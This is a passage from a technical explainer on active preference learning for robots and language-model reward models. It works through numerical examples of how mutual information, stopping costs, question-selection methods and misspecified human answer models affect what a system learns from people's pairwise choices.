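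Both differences are absolute values, and c₀ is a constant. For the cup-carrying robot, the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1) has cost c₀, while the pair with ΔΦ = (1, 0), which differs only in slowness, has cost c₀ − 1. With the three equally likely candidates, the first pair gives 0.48 bits of information and the second gives 0.17. Under this cost, the robot chooses the second pair, accepting about two thirds less information in order to ask about only one feature.

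This discount is very large, since an answer carries at most 1 bit of information. The discount also depends on the units of the features. The researchers scaled every feature to a variance of 1 across random trajectories, so differences greater than 1 were probably common in their pool. The discount may therefore have influenced the choice of questions more than the information did.

To set c₀, they first simulated 100 people. For each one, they found the first point at which the cosine between the learned and true weights stayed within a range of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They calculated the c₀ that would make the best net value zero at that point, then averaged these values across the 100 people. They tested the average on 100 new simulated people.

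On all four tasks, the robot stopped close to the point where its total net value was highest, and the result was similar when every question had the same cost. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. If net values start positive and fall steadily, the total is highest just before they turn negative, which is when the rule stops. The simulations suggest that net values usually followed this pattern. They don't show how much a robot that planned ahead could have gained, because the comparison was with the same greedy robot stopping earlier or later.

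The tuning also barely reflects the value of anyone's time, because it sets the cost so that the robot stops when learning levels off, whether each question takes five seconds or five minutes. Because tuning requires the true weights, a designer has to do it on simulated people and hope that real users resemble them. In the researchers' study with real people, everyone answered a fixed number of questions, so the stopping rule has been tested only in simulation.

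### Pricing a person's time

To use the rule with real people, a designer has to say how many bits a minute of their time is worth. The choice strongly affects the number of questions. Once the robot has asked many well-spread questions, and its posterior is roughly Gaussian, the next one is worth about

I ≈ d / (2n ln 2),

where d is the number of weights and n is the number of questions so far. This follows from the Gaussian update, in which each answer adds a similar amount of precision to what the robot already has. With four weights and a cost of 0.1 bits per question, the robot stops after about 29 questions. If each takes 20 seconds, that is about ten minutes, at a price of 0.3 bits per minute. Halving the price doubles the number of questions. With eight weights, the robot would ask about 58 questions at the original price.

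Information theory can't determine how much information a question must provide to be worth the user's time. Ten more minutes of questions may be worthwhile for a robot that will carry someone's coffee every day for years, but not for one that will do it once. A designer could simulate how much each extra question improves the robot's behaviour, then ask users how many minutes they would spend for that improvement. The threshold would then reflect the behaviour people get, although it would still be based on an average over simulated people whose preferences may differ from the user's.

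The penalty for asking a question should cover all the time it takes, including the wait while the robot computes it, which was about 45 seconds in the study by Palan and colleagues. Some questions take longer to watch or answer than others, so using the same penalty for every question can be misleading.

When questions take different amounts of time, subtracting a time penalty from their benefit can rank them differently from dividing their benefit by time. Suppose one question provides 0.5 bits in 30 seconds and another provides 0.3 bits in 10 seconds. With a penalty of 0.3 bits per minute, the first has a net value of 0.35 bits and the second 0.25, so the robot asks the first. Golovin and Krause's rule would instead divide the expected benefit by the time, which favours the second question, at 1.8 bits per minute against 1.0. The order matters little if there is time for both. Dividing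 makes more sense if the person might leave at any moment or has agreed to a fixed number of minutes.

A designer can also fix either the time or the information, which avoids having to weigh one against the other. With a fixed time, the robot asks the most informative questions it can until the time runs out. Merker and colleagues did this with ten questions per task. Lindley suggested experimenting until the results have provided a chosen amount of information. That suits a task where the robot must reach a certain level of confidence before it acts, but someone who answers inconsistently could face a very long session.

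## Does choosing questions this way beat other ways of choosing them?

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared choosing questions by mutual information with choosing them by volume removal. Mutual information led to faster learning in all the simulated tasks they compared, and people found its questions easier. Studies since 2017 have had mixed results on whether it beats drawing questions at random, which takes no computation and often produces easy questions too.

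### Simulations against volume removal

The 2019 simulations covered four tasks. The simplest was a linear system, an abstract machine whose next state is a weighted sum of its current state and the commands it receives. The other three had four features each:

- **Driving:** keeping to a lane, speed, heading, and closeness to another car.
- **Tossing an object towards baskets:** how far it flies, how high, how often it flips, and how close it lands to a basket.
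- **Reaching with a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base:** distance to the target, height above the table, distance from an obstacle, and speed.

For each task, the researchers drew 100 sets of true weights at random and simulated a person with each set. The robot chose its questions from a pool of 500,000 pairs built from random actions. The researchers tracked the cosine between the learned and true weights, averaged over 100 samples from the posterior, as the number of questions grew.

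The cosine rose faster with mutual information on all four tasks. Letting people answer "about equal" sped up learning under both criteria, and learning was still faster with mutual information. When the robot discarded those answers instead of learning from them, it learned more slowly on every task except the linear system, where the difference was very small.

A fixed pool puts volume removal at a disadvantage, because pairs of nearly identical clips score close to its maximum. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on three tasks with an optimiser that built the trajectories directly. They left out the Fetch arm because the optimisation would have taken too long. Choosing questions by mutual information still led to faster learning, so its advantage doesn't depend on the pool.

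The researchers also counted how often the simulated people wrongly picked the trajectory with the lower reward. Mutual information led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions. Random questions are fairly easy because two random trajectories usually differ a lot. If the features varied independently and followed a bell curve, a simulated person would get about 27% of random questions wrong, compared with 50% for someone who guesses.

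The easiest questions can provide almost no information, so a low number of wrong answers doesn't mean that the robot learned much. The paper's claim about learning speed concerns volume removal, so the small difference in wrong answers doesn't show how much faster the robot learns than it would with random questions.

The simulated people also followed exactly the answer model the robot assumed. This especially favours mutual information, because its advantage over volume removal comes from predicting which questions people will get wrong.

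### The user study

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a physical Fetch robot. In each experiment, a participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each method. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which method had produced each one.

After each question, participants rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the two options apart. At the end of the two simulated tasks, they compared two trajectories, each the best under the weights that one of the methods had learned.

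| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing | Easier with mutual information (p < 0.005) | Easier with mutual information (p < 0.005) | Easier with mutual information (p < 0.005) |
| Pairs people could not tell apart | Fewer with mutual information (p < 0.05) | Fewer with mutual information (p < 0.005) | No significant difference reported |
| Preferred final behaviour | Mutual information (p < 0.05) | Mutual information (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

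This is good evidence that people find these questions easier than those chosen by volume removal, because the same people judged both kinds and the result held on all three tasks. The preference for the final behaviour matters more, since it suggests that the robot also learned better weights from the same number of answers.

However, the study did not include random questions for comparison. Volume removal is a weak baseline for how easy questions are to answer because it can give its top score to a pair of identical clips, and the simulations suggest that random questions might have done nearly as well on this measure. Participants also ranked the features, described in plain language, before the questions began, to encourage consistent answers. This probably made them behave more like the answer model than people who haven't thought about their priorities would.

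The later mini-golf study, by some of the same researchers, did compare chosen questions with random ones, and the robot predicted new answers better after the chosen questions. But that study had only ten participants, and the reward depended on two features.

### Early results with neural networks

The first well-known test with neural-network rewards had mixed results. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer. From a large sample of pairs, they selected those on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this a "crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks.

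Their score is closely related to mutual information. If p is one network's predicted probability that the person picks the first clip, and p̄ is the average over the ensemble, then for small disagreements

I ≈ variance of p / (2 ln 2 × p̄(1 − p̄)).

Like mutual information, the variance is zero for identical clips, because every network predicts 0.5. In the cup-carrying example, it is 0.14 for the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1) and 0.004 when ΔΦ is a tenth as large. So the formula probably wasn't the main problem. A small ensemble may be a poor measure of the robot's uncertainty.

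*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) also found no significant improvement in a test on real human judgements. It used an ensemble to choose which pairs of text summaries to learn from, trying both the variance rule and a rule that picks one network at random and takes the item that network scores highest. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew exactly how noisy the answers were, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

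The dissertation *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* sought to explain the mixed results from 2017. It found that whether actively choosing questions beats random selection depends strongly on the environment and the task. PreferenceEKF gained no significant advantage from actively chosen questions, although some of the methods compared with it did.

### Choosing pairs for language models

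Three 2026 studies tested ways of choosing which pairs to compare when training language models. All three used AI judges instead of human ones, which made large experiments affordable, and their results differed widely.

The most favourable result comes from the Google DeepMind report by Asghari and colleagues, which compared two ways of choosing questions while training a language model with 9 billion parameters. Both versions sampled 16 responses to each prompt and updated the model after every 64 choices. The control asked about two of the 16 responses at random, while the other version asked about the pair whose predicted outcome varied most across an ensemble of 100 networks. That version's responses beat the original model's more often than the control's did.

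This is a fairer test of how questions are chosen than the headline tenfold saving, which was measured against a system that collected all its choices before training. The two versions also used different reward networks, but the researchers found that the larger network didn't help their other methods, so the better choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing comparisons actively. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without first fitting a separate reward model. It tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, several AI judges, and data on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with three runs per condition.

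The active method first picked the prompts where the model's own responses varied most. From those prompts, it picked the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, judge and model, though many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on randomly selected pairs and 49.0% after training on actively selected ones.

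Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time isn't worthwhile with an AI judge. It might be acceptable with expensive human experts if active selection saved them some work, but it didn't in this study.

Active selection did help in some fragile cases. With the smaller Gemma model and a judge called Beaver, random selection cut accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged. Results varied widely between runs because some collapsed and others didn't. In one collapsed run, the model eventually gave only empty responses, yet the judge still preferred them to the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

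The study doesn't test mutual information. A large difference in implicit reward suggests that the model can already predict the answer, in which case the question provides little information. At the start of training, the implicit reward is zero for every response because the trained model and its reference are identical, so the method has no useful way to rank pairs in the first round.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared several ways of choosing two of the responses. An AI judge then picked the better of the two. They used the resulting data to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

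| How the system chose the two responses | Gain for the fine-tuned model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest uncertainty about the answer (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A likely best response against a likely worst one (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |

The researchers treated differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as too small to count. By that standard, InfoMax did worse than random selection for fine-tuning and about the same for reward models. The two methods that looked for a gap in quality beat random selection for both types of model.

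Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for their quality gap worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models: a model needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on the full set without active selection. The method requires fewer judgements but doesn't reduce computing, because the system had to generate 30 responses per prompt.

InfoMax takes an upper and a lower estimate of each response's reward, calculates the highest and lowest probability that one response beats the other, and picks the pair with the widest range. Despite its name, it doesn't measure mutual information. It treats the two rewards as if they could vary separately. Suppose two responses are nearly identical and each reward is uncertain by 1 in either direction. InfoMax gives a range of 0.12 to 0.88, although the two rewards would rise and fall together and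 the true probability is close to 0.5. It can therefore favour pairs whose comparison reveals almost nothing, as volume removal does.

The results also depend on what the data is for. When a robot is learning someone's reward weights, a close choice between two mediocre trajectories can be very informative. But DPO trains the model to produce responses more like the preferred one, so a pair that is informative about the judge's preferences can still be poor training data if the preferred response is mediocre.

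### What decides the outcome

Careful selection helps most when the pool contains many useless questions and a few good ones. Suppose only 1% of the pairs in the cup-carrying robot's pool differ in how far the robot stays from the person. With 30 questions chosen at random, there is a 74% chance that none concerns distance. A robot that tracks its uncertainty about the distance weight can ask about it immediately.

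Choosing questions carefully gains little if nearly every pair is informative. Oh and colleagues suggest this is why random selection did so well in their study, since the model's own responses already formed a rich pool. But such pools can also contain uninformative pairs. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the 16 responses to a question about a comment's sentiment included both "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Their method instead chose two responses that disagreed about the sentiment.

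Selection also depends on how accurately the system estimates its own uncertainty. Suppose that the plausible reward models are evenly divided on 5% of the questions in a pool, and that 90% of the models agree on each of the remaining questions. If the system draws five models as an ensemble and scores questions by how evenly the ensemble splits, the top score goes to three-to-two splits. These occur on 62.5% of the evenly divided questions and 8.1% of the nearly settled ones. Because there are so many more nearly settled questions, they make up 71% of those with the top score.

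Even so, 29% of the selected questions would be open, compared with 5% of random ones. A small ensemble should still help if its networks are a fair sample of the plausible reward models. If the networks share the same mistakes, the selected questions may be no better than random, and the system may concentrate on unusual pairs unlike those it will need to judge.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) show that the way a method represents uncertainty matters a lot. They compared eight methods of choosing comparisons to train reward models, using responses from three language models on two data sets. Existing reward models supplied the preferences in place of people. Two related methods learned most efficiently and had the most stable results. Both treat the last layer of the network as a weighted sum of features and choose pairs expected to reduce uncertainty about its weights.

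One of the two takes earlier answers into account. For a single question, its ranking is the same as ranking by mutual information under a Gaussian posterior:

I = ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)V),

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, V is the variance of the reward difference, and β is 1. For small values this matches the approximation given earlier for a narrow posterior. Both methods did better than BatchBALD, which estimates the mutual information for a whole batch of questions from a Bayesian neural network. So a method based on the same principle can do well or badly depending on how it represents uncertainty.

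The simpler approach works only if the last layer's features capture what people care about, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge requires a well-trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that researchers have not fully studied how accurate such approximations are for deep reward models.

Random selection generally needs more answers than well-chosen questions to reach the same accuracy. If people never made mistakes and the robot had to find one weight between 0 and 1, ten well-chosen questions would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. Ten questions with random thresholds would narrow it to about a sixth on average, and it would take about 2,000 of them to match the well-chosen ones. The advantage is much smaller with real people because they make mistakes on close questions.

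With enough answers, though, random selection can catch up. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* simulated comparisons between 100 items with hidden scores, using 100 random seeds. Its adaptive method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model trained on random pairs overtook it only after more than 17,500 comparisons, over three times the number of possible pairs.

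That adaptive method is described as using mutual information, but it scores each pair by p(1 − p), which is half the volume removal score and leaves out the person's own uncertainty. This omission does less harm when the aim is to rank 100 separate items, because working out their order requires comparing items with similar scores. The simulation also gave each item its own score to learn, whereas a reward model can apply what it learns from one response to similar ones.

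Useful questions may not run out so quickly when training a language model, because the model keeps producing new responses as it improves. Asghari and colleagues project that their full system's advantage over conventional training will grow with more data, from tenfold to a thousandfold at a million choices. The thousandfold figure is extrapolated well beyond the data they collected, and it reflects the whole system, not just the choice of pairs.

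Having more features can make selection less valuable, because random questions then differ less in how informative they are. For a given level of uncertainty, the information in an answer grows with the squared length of ΔΦ as long as the choice stays close. If the feature differences between clips are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest squared length among 500,000 random pairs is about eight times the average with four features, but only about 1.5 times with 200.

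This may be one reason selection worked well in the robotics tasks, which had two to four features, and less reliably with neural networks, which have thousands of parameters. But real features are rarely independent. If a few of them vary in almost every pair and an important one hardly ever does, random questions will rarely reveal how much that one matters, regardless of the number of features.

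## What happens when people do not answer as the model assumes?

The robot uses its answer model to choose each question and to interpret the answer, so an error in the model affects both steps. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person sees both clips correctly, weighs every feature, and keeps the same preferences and reliability throughout. People break each of these assumptions. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of the problems but have tested many of them only in simulation.

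### Options that look the same

A person who can't tell two clips apart has to guess, and the robot treats the guess as a preference. To avoid this, Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "about equal" and added a parameter, δ, to the answer model. If t is β w·ΔΦ, the three answers have these probabilities:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − t))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + t))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second).

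When δ is 0, nobody says "about equal" and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. With a larger δ, people need a bigger difference between the clips before they choose one. The researchers call δ the minimum perceivable difference, but it isn't a sharp threshold. When δ is 2, a person shown two identical clips still picks one over the other 24% of the time.

The robot can learn a lot about the weights from an "about equal" answer. For the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1), the three equally likely candidates and β = 3, adding this option with δ = 1 raises the mutual information from 0.48 to 0.63 bits. If the person chooses it, the probability of C, under which both features matter equally, rises from 0.33 to 0.70. Without this option, the robot needed two contradictory answers to raise that probability to 0.73.

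A new user's δ is unknown, but the robot can learn it along with the weights. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated people whose δ ranged from 0 to 2. The robot learned fastest when it was given each person's δ. When it was told only that δ wasn't negative, it still learned faster than when people had to choose one of the two options. These simulated people followed the three-answer model exactly, and the study with real people didn't offer the third answer.

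When δ is unknown, the robot can score each question by how much its answer would reveal about the weights and δ together. This takes fairly little computation, but the robot may use some questions to learn δ. It could instead count only information about the weights, averaged over the plausible values of δ. That requires a separate set of weight samples for every value of δ, so 100 values with 100 samples each would take 10,000 samples instead of 100. The simulations used the first method.

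### People who are more or less reliable

The robot can learn β in the same way if the designer fixes the length of w, for example at exactly 1.

Learning β keeps the robot from becoming overconfident when answers are inconsistent. The robot reached a probability of 0.73 for C after two contradictory answers by assuming that β was 3. If it starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 3 or 0.5, the probability of C is only 0.47, because a careless person (β = 0.5) with any of the three sets of weights could easily have given those answers. The probability that the person is careless rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

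An unknown β also changes which questions are worth asking. When one trajectory is better on both features, as with ΔΦ = (1, 1), the answer carries only 0.006 bits if β is known. If β could be either 3 or 0.5, the answer carries 0.14 bits, nearly all of it about β, so the question works like an attention check in an online survey. The pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1) is still more informative, at 0.26 bits.

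A single β can't capture someone who is sure of some answers and unsure of others. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) learned which vibrations a person liked on an Xbox controller, using a Gaussian-process reward over four settings, including intensity and rhythm. They asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and their system converted each rating into a noise level, from 9.0 for the least confident answers to 0.01 for the most confident. If one vibration's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the model gives the person a 54% chance of picking the better one when their confidence is 1, 72% when it is 3 and almost 100% when it is 5.

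The system chose its questions by mutual information. The person's confidence in an answer wasn't available in advance, so the system assumed the same noise for every candidate question. It therefore used confidence ratings to adjust what it learned from each answer, but not to learn which kinds of question a person finds hard.

Thirteen people each answered 40 questions, taking about 13 minutes on average. The system then correctly predicted 92.3% of their answers on a test of four questions per person. The test was fairly easy, since one question compared the predicted best vibration with the predicted worst, and another repeated an earlier question with the options swapped. The study also had no group without confidence ratings, so it doesn't show whether the ratings helped.

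This way of using confidence also discards some information. People are often unsure because they like both options about equally, and the "about equal" model learns from that. Zhang and colleagues instead treat an unsure answer as noisy, so the system learns almost nothing from it. At the other extreme, a person who presses the wrong button and reports a confidence of 5 could seriously mislead the system. The researchers acknowledge that people may use the scale differently and suggest adapting the conversion to each person.

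### How long people take to answer

Response times could provide similar information without an extra question, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It assumes that a person adds up noisy evidence about which option is better until the total reaches a barrier, a, on one side or the other. This total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, u.

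*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version of this model, in which

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au).

The first line is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. A cautious person has a high barrier, so they answer more slowly and more consistently. For someone with a = 1.5, which corresponds to β = 3, the model predicts:

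| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.50 |

People's choices are almost the same whether the difference is 2 or 3, but their decision time is a third shorter at 3. Response times therefore help most on easy questions, where the choice is predictable, and add little on close ones.

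Response times can also separate β from the strength of a person's preferences, which choices alone can't do. Someone with a = 1.5 and a reward difference of 1 picks the better option as often as someone with a = 0.5 and a difference of 3. Under this model, though, the first person takes nine times as long to choose.

Dividing the average choice (counting the two options as 1 and −1) by the average decision time gives u/a, so an ordinary linear regression can estimate the weights. In simulations based on three real data sets, this method identified a person's favourite option with fewer errors than methods that used only the choices. But it averages over repeats of the same question, and a robot usually asks each question once. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) instead fits a formula that uses the time and choice from each answer, and also works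 with other models of decision-making. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) multiplies the posterior by the probability of each response time, a step that would fit easily into the robot's usual update.

Response times are harder to interpret when people compare clips of a robot. A person may spend ten seconds watching and one second deciding, and they may replay a clip or get distracted. The 2024 method assumes that the time spent on everything except deciding is the same for every question. *ResponseRank* (2025) also notes that the link between response time and preference strength is complicated.

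### Options that are too different

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is easy whenever one option has a much higher reward, however different the options are in other ways. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) that people also struggle to compare options that have little in common. They propose a new answer model and a method called Info-Synth, which uses that model to construct questions.

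Info-Synth doesn't use a weighted sum. It represents a person's ideal as a point in the space of features and assumes that they prefer options closer to it. If D₁ and D₂ are the squared distances from the ideal to the two options, then

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = (D₂ − D₁) / (σ₀ √(D₁² + D₂²)).

The constant σ₀ sets the overall noise. In the model, the denominator makes people's answers less reliable when both options are far from their ideal. Suppose someone's ideal speed is 5 metres per second and σ₀ is 0.3. They would choose correctly between 6 and 7 about 92% of the time, but between 16 and 17 only 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model based on squared distances would make the second choice easier, because its difference in squared distance is 23 instead of 3.

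Info-Synth then constructs a question directly, without searching a pool:

1. It puts the midpoint of the two options at the current mean estimate of the ideal, so that both answers are equally likely.
2. It separates the options along the direction in which it is most uncertain.
3. It searches for the best distance between them, starting with each option at √(total variance) from the midpoint.

If every ideal speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, the starting distance gives a choice between about 2.1 and 7.9. This is close to the choice between 2 and 8 selected using mutual information under the earlier model.

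As the estimate improves, the options move closer together. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, the starting distance gives a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which Bıyık and colleagues used as an example of a question nobody could answer. Yet the new model predicts that someone whose ideal is 5.1 would choose correctly 97% of the time, because it depends only on the ratio of the two distances and so has no smallest noticeable difference. Adding a fixed amount of noise to each distance would correct this.

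On artificial data, Info-Synth did about as well as an earlier method for constructing questions when noise was very low, and clearly better when it was higher. The earlier method was designed for a different answer model, so the comparison is imperfect, as Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge. They also used answers that three people had given about text summaries. Here the system could ask only about existing pairs, so it used the three rules above to narrow the pool and calculated mutual information only for the remaining pairs. It predicted answers about as well as a search of the whole pool and took much less time.

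In a third test, Info-Synth tuned the steering of a simulated wheeled robot and did best in every experiment. A program answered in place of the engineer by comparing tracking errors. Its answers became more reliable as the difference in error grew, however different the two settings were. None of the three tests measured whether people find very different options hard to compare, so the evidence mainly shows that constructing questions directly is fast and effective.

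### People who attend to only some features

When a person neglects some features while demonstrating, Merker and colleagues correct the starting distribution for those features and tell the person what to concentrate on. They tested both steps in two simulated tasks, carrying a coffee cup and carrying a utensil near a stove.

Across 20 combinations of features neglected in the demonstrations, the corrected distribution beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, measured by the true reward of the trajectories each robot ranked highest. The largest gain in any combination was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the neglected features were the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

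Much of the gain came from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly suggested about the neglected features. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less. The robot could also wrongly classify a feature as neglected when the person had demonstrated it well. It then discarded good information and did worse at first, until the person's answers replaced what was lost.

In simulation, the explanations made little difference when there were two neglected features. With one, the robot did well at first and then got worse as it asked more questions. If a person looks only at the distance from people, they will usually pick the trajectory that keeps further away, whether they care about that distance a little or a lot, so their answers don't show how to balance it against the other features. As the robot became more confident that distance mattered, that weight grew, and because the length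 of w is limited, the weights it had learned from the demonstrations shrank.

Twelve people then did the coffee task with and without each of the two steps, answering ten questions about each of two neglected features in each condition. The corrected distribution and the explanations each improved the robot's behaviour (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them worked best. With explanations, people found the questions easier and understood their purpose better, and their average workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

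Participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another liked balancing the features for themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot resolves each feature, but they haven't tested when to do it.

The robot's task was easier in the study than it would be in practice. A simulated person gave the demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which features that person had neglected. They also told participants what the robot should aim for and showed them three good examples. These choices let the researchers measure success exactly, but the results don't show how well the method would learn people's own preferences.

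### Preferences that change during the questions

Some people are still working out what they want while they answer. This is especially likely with moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences settled only after several questions. Some of the simulated people simplified their reasoning to save effort, some took more features into account, and some changed their minds completely.

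The study compared random questions with two active methods. One chose the comparison closest to its current decision boundary, and the other was the mutual-information method of Houlsby and colleagues. With few features, the mutual-information method recovered from all three kinds of change and soon did better than random questions. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse.

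Active selection has trouble with changing preferences because it avoids questions whose answers it can already predict. If the robot's model gives one answer a 99% probability, the question can provide at most 0.08 bits of information, so the robot is unlikely to ask it again and may not detect that the person's preferences have changed. Random selection will sometimes ask about the same issue again.

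A designer could reduce this problem by giving older answers less weight. If each answer loses 5% of its weight with every new question, an answer from 20 questions ago counts for about a third as much as the latest one. Zhou and Biyik's filter has a similar effect because it adds some uncertainty before each update. But a person with stable preferences then has to answer more questions.

The kind of inconsistency matters too. Choosing questions by mutual information still beat choosing them at random when the simulated people made more mistakes on close choices, as Bradley–Terry assumes. When their weights varied at random from one answer to the next, it beat random choice only if the variation was small.

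Keswani and colleagues also tested the system on people who reasoned in a way it couldn't represent. For example, some followed a short series of yes-or-no rules, while the system fitted a weighted sum. When the mismatch was large, actively chosen questions worked about as well as random ones. Better questions can help the system find the best weighted sum faster, but that sum may still predict the person's choices badly.

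### How much a wrong answer model matters

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much its errors affect the learned reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward if an adversary chooses the biases. They also show that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Improving the model is then worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

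Comparisons between similar clips are more sensitive to small biases than comparisons between very different ones. Suppose a person who weights slowness and distance equally sees a pair with ΔΦ = (0.01, −0.01) many times. They should pick each clip half the time, but a slight habit makes them pick the first one 52% of the time. With β = 3, the weight on slowness would have to exceed the weight on distance by 2.7 to produce this rate. The largest difference the model allows is 1.4, so the robot would settle on extreme weights. For a pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1), the same habit would shift the estimated difference by only 0.03. Choosing questions by mutual information favours the second pair, so it offers some protection against this error.

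Larger errors often come from a wrong model of how people decide. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that assumed the usual noisy rationality. The wrong assumption affected the robots' errors far more than the kind of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality wrongly concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

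A robot can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes someone who buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this will wrongly infer that they like flashy packaging. In the worst case, this error pushes the robot towards the opposite of the true reward. Comparison questions reduce the risk because the robot chooses both options, although the person may still miss something important in one of the clips.

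### Why choosing questions can make errors worse

When the robot scores a question, it uses its answer model to calculate how uncertain the person will be. Among questions whose answers it can't predict, it therefore prefers those that the person should answer most reliably according to the model. If the model overestimates how reliably the person answers some kinds of question, the robot will tend to choose those.

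Suppose the cup-carrying robot has narrowed the weights down to A and B, which are equally likely, and still assumes that β is 3. It scores the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1) at 0.72 bits because it expects the person to answer correctly 95% of the time. But suppose the two clips are so different that people can't compare them and so pick one at random. After one answer, the robot is 95% sure of either A or B, and it is wrong half the time. Repeating the question doesn't help, because after any odd number of answers the robot is at least 95% sure and still wrong half the time.

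A pair with ΔΦ = (0.3, −0.3) might work much better. If people answer it as the model predicts, they are right 71% of the time, so repeated answers would eventually identify the correct weights. The robot scores this pair at only 0.13 bits, so it does not select it. Random selection would include some pairs of each kind, and the reliable answers could gradually correct for the misleading ones.

A designer could check whether a person answers as the model assumes by mixing in some random questions and comparing the answers with the robot's predictions. The robot's uncertainty estimate won't reveal a mismatch, because it is calculated from the same faulty model. Suppose the model gives each of ten such predictions a 90% chance of being right, but only six are. If the model were correct, six or fewer would be right about 1% of the time, so the designer should suspect the answer model or the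 list of features before asking the person more questions.

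## Should questions aim at the weights or at the behaviour they lead to?

Knowing more about the weights doesn't always change what the robot does. Suppose the cup-carrying robot is in a room with only two usable routes. The slow route has features (1, 0.3). The wide route is fast but keeps well clear of the person, with features (0.2, 1). The three candidate weights give these rewards:

| Weights | Slow route | Wide route | Better route |
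|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | Slow |
| B = (0, 1) | 0.30 | 1.00 | Wide |
| C = (0.71, 0.71) | 0.92 | 0.85 | Slow |

If earlier answers have ruled out B and left A and C equally likely, the choice of route is already settled, because A and C lead to the same one. But a comparison with ΔΦ = (1, −1) would still provide 0.21 bits about the weights, so a robot that maximises mutual information would keep asking. Even at the start, when all three candidates are equally likely, only 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the weights concern the choice of route.

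### Scoring a question by the decision it improves

The most direct alternative is the expected value of information, a standard criterion in preference elicitation. It measures how much better the robot expects its final choice to be after hearing the answer:

value(Q) = Σ_q P(q | Q) × (best expected reward after answer q) − (best expected reward now).

With all three candidates equally likely, the slow route has an expected reward of 0.74 and the wide route 0.68, so the robot would take the slow one. Suppose it first asks about two trajectories that differ only in slowness. If the person picks the slower one, the robot keeps to the slow route and expects a reward of 0.82. If they pick the faster one, it switches to the wide route and expects 0.92. The average of these two rewards, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.84, so asking the question raises the expected reward by 0.10.

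The table compares this question with two others, using β = 3 as before.

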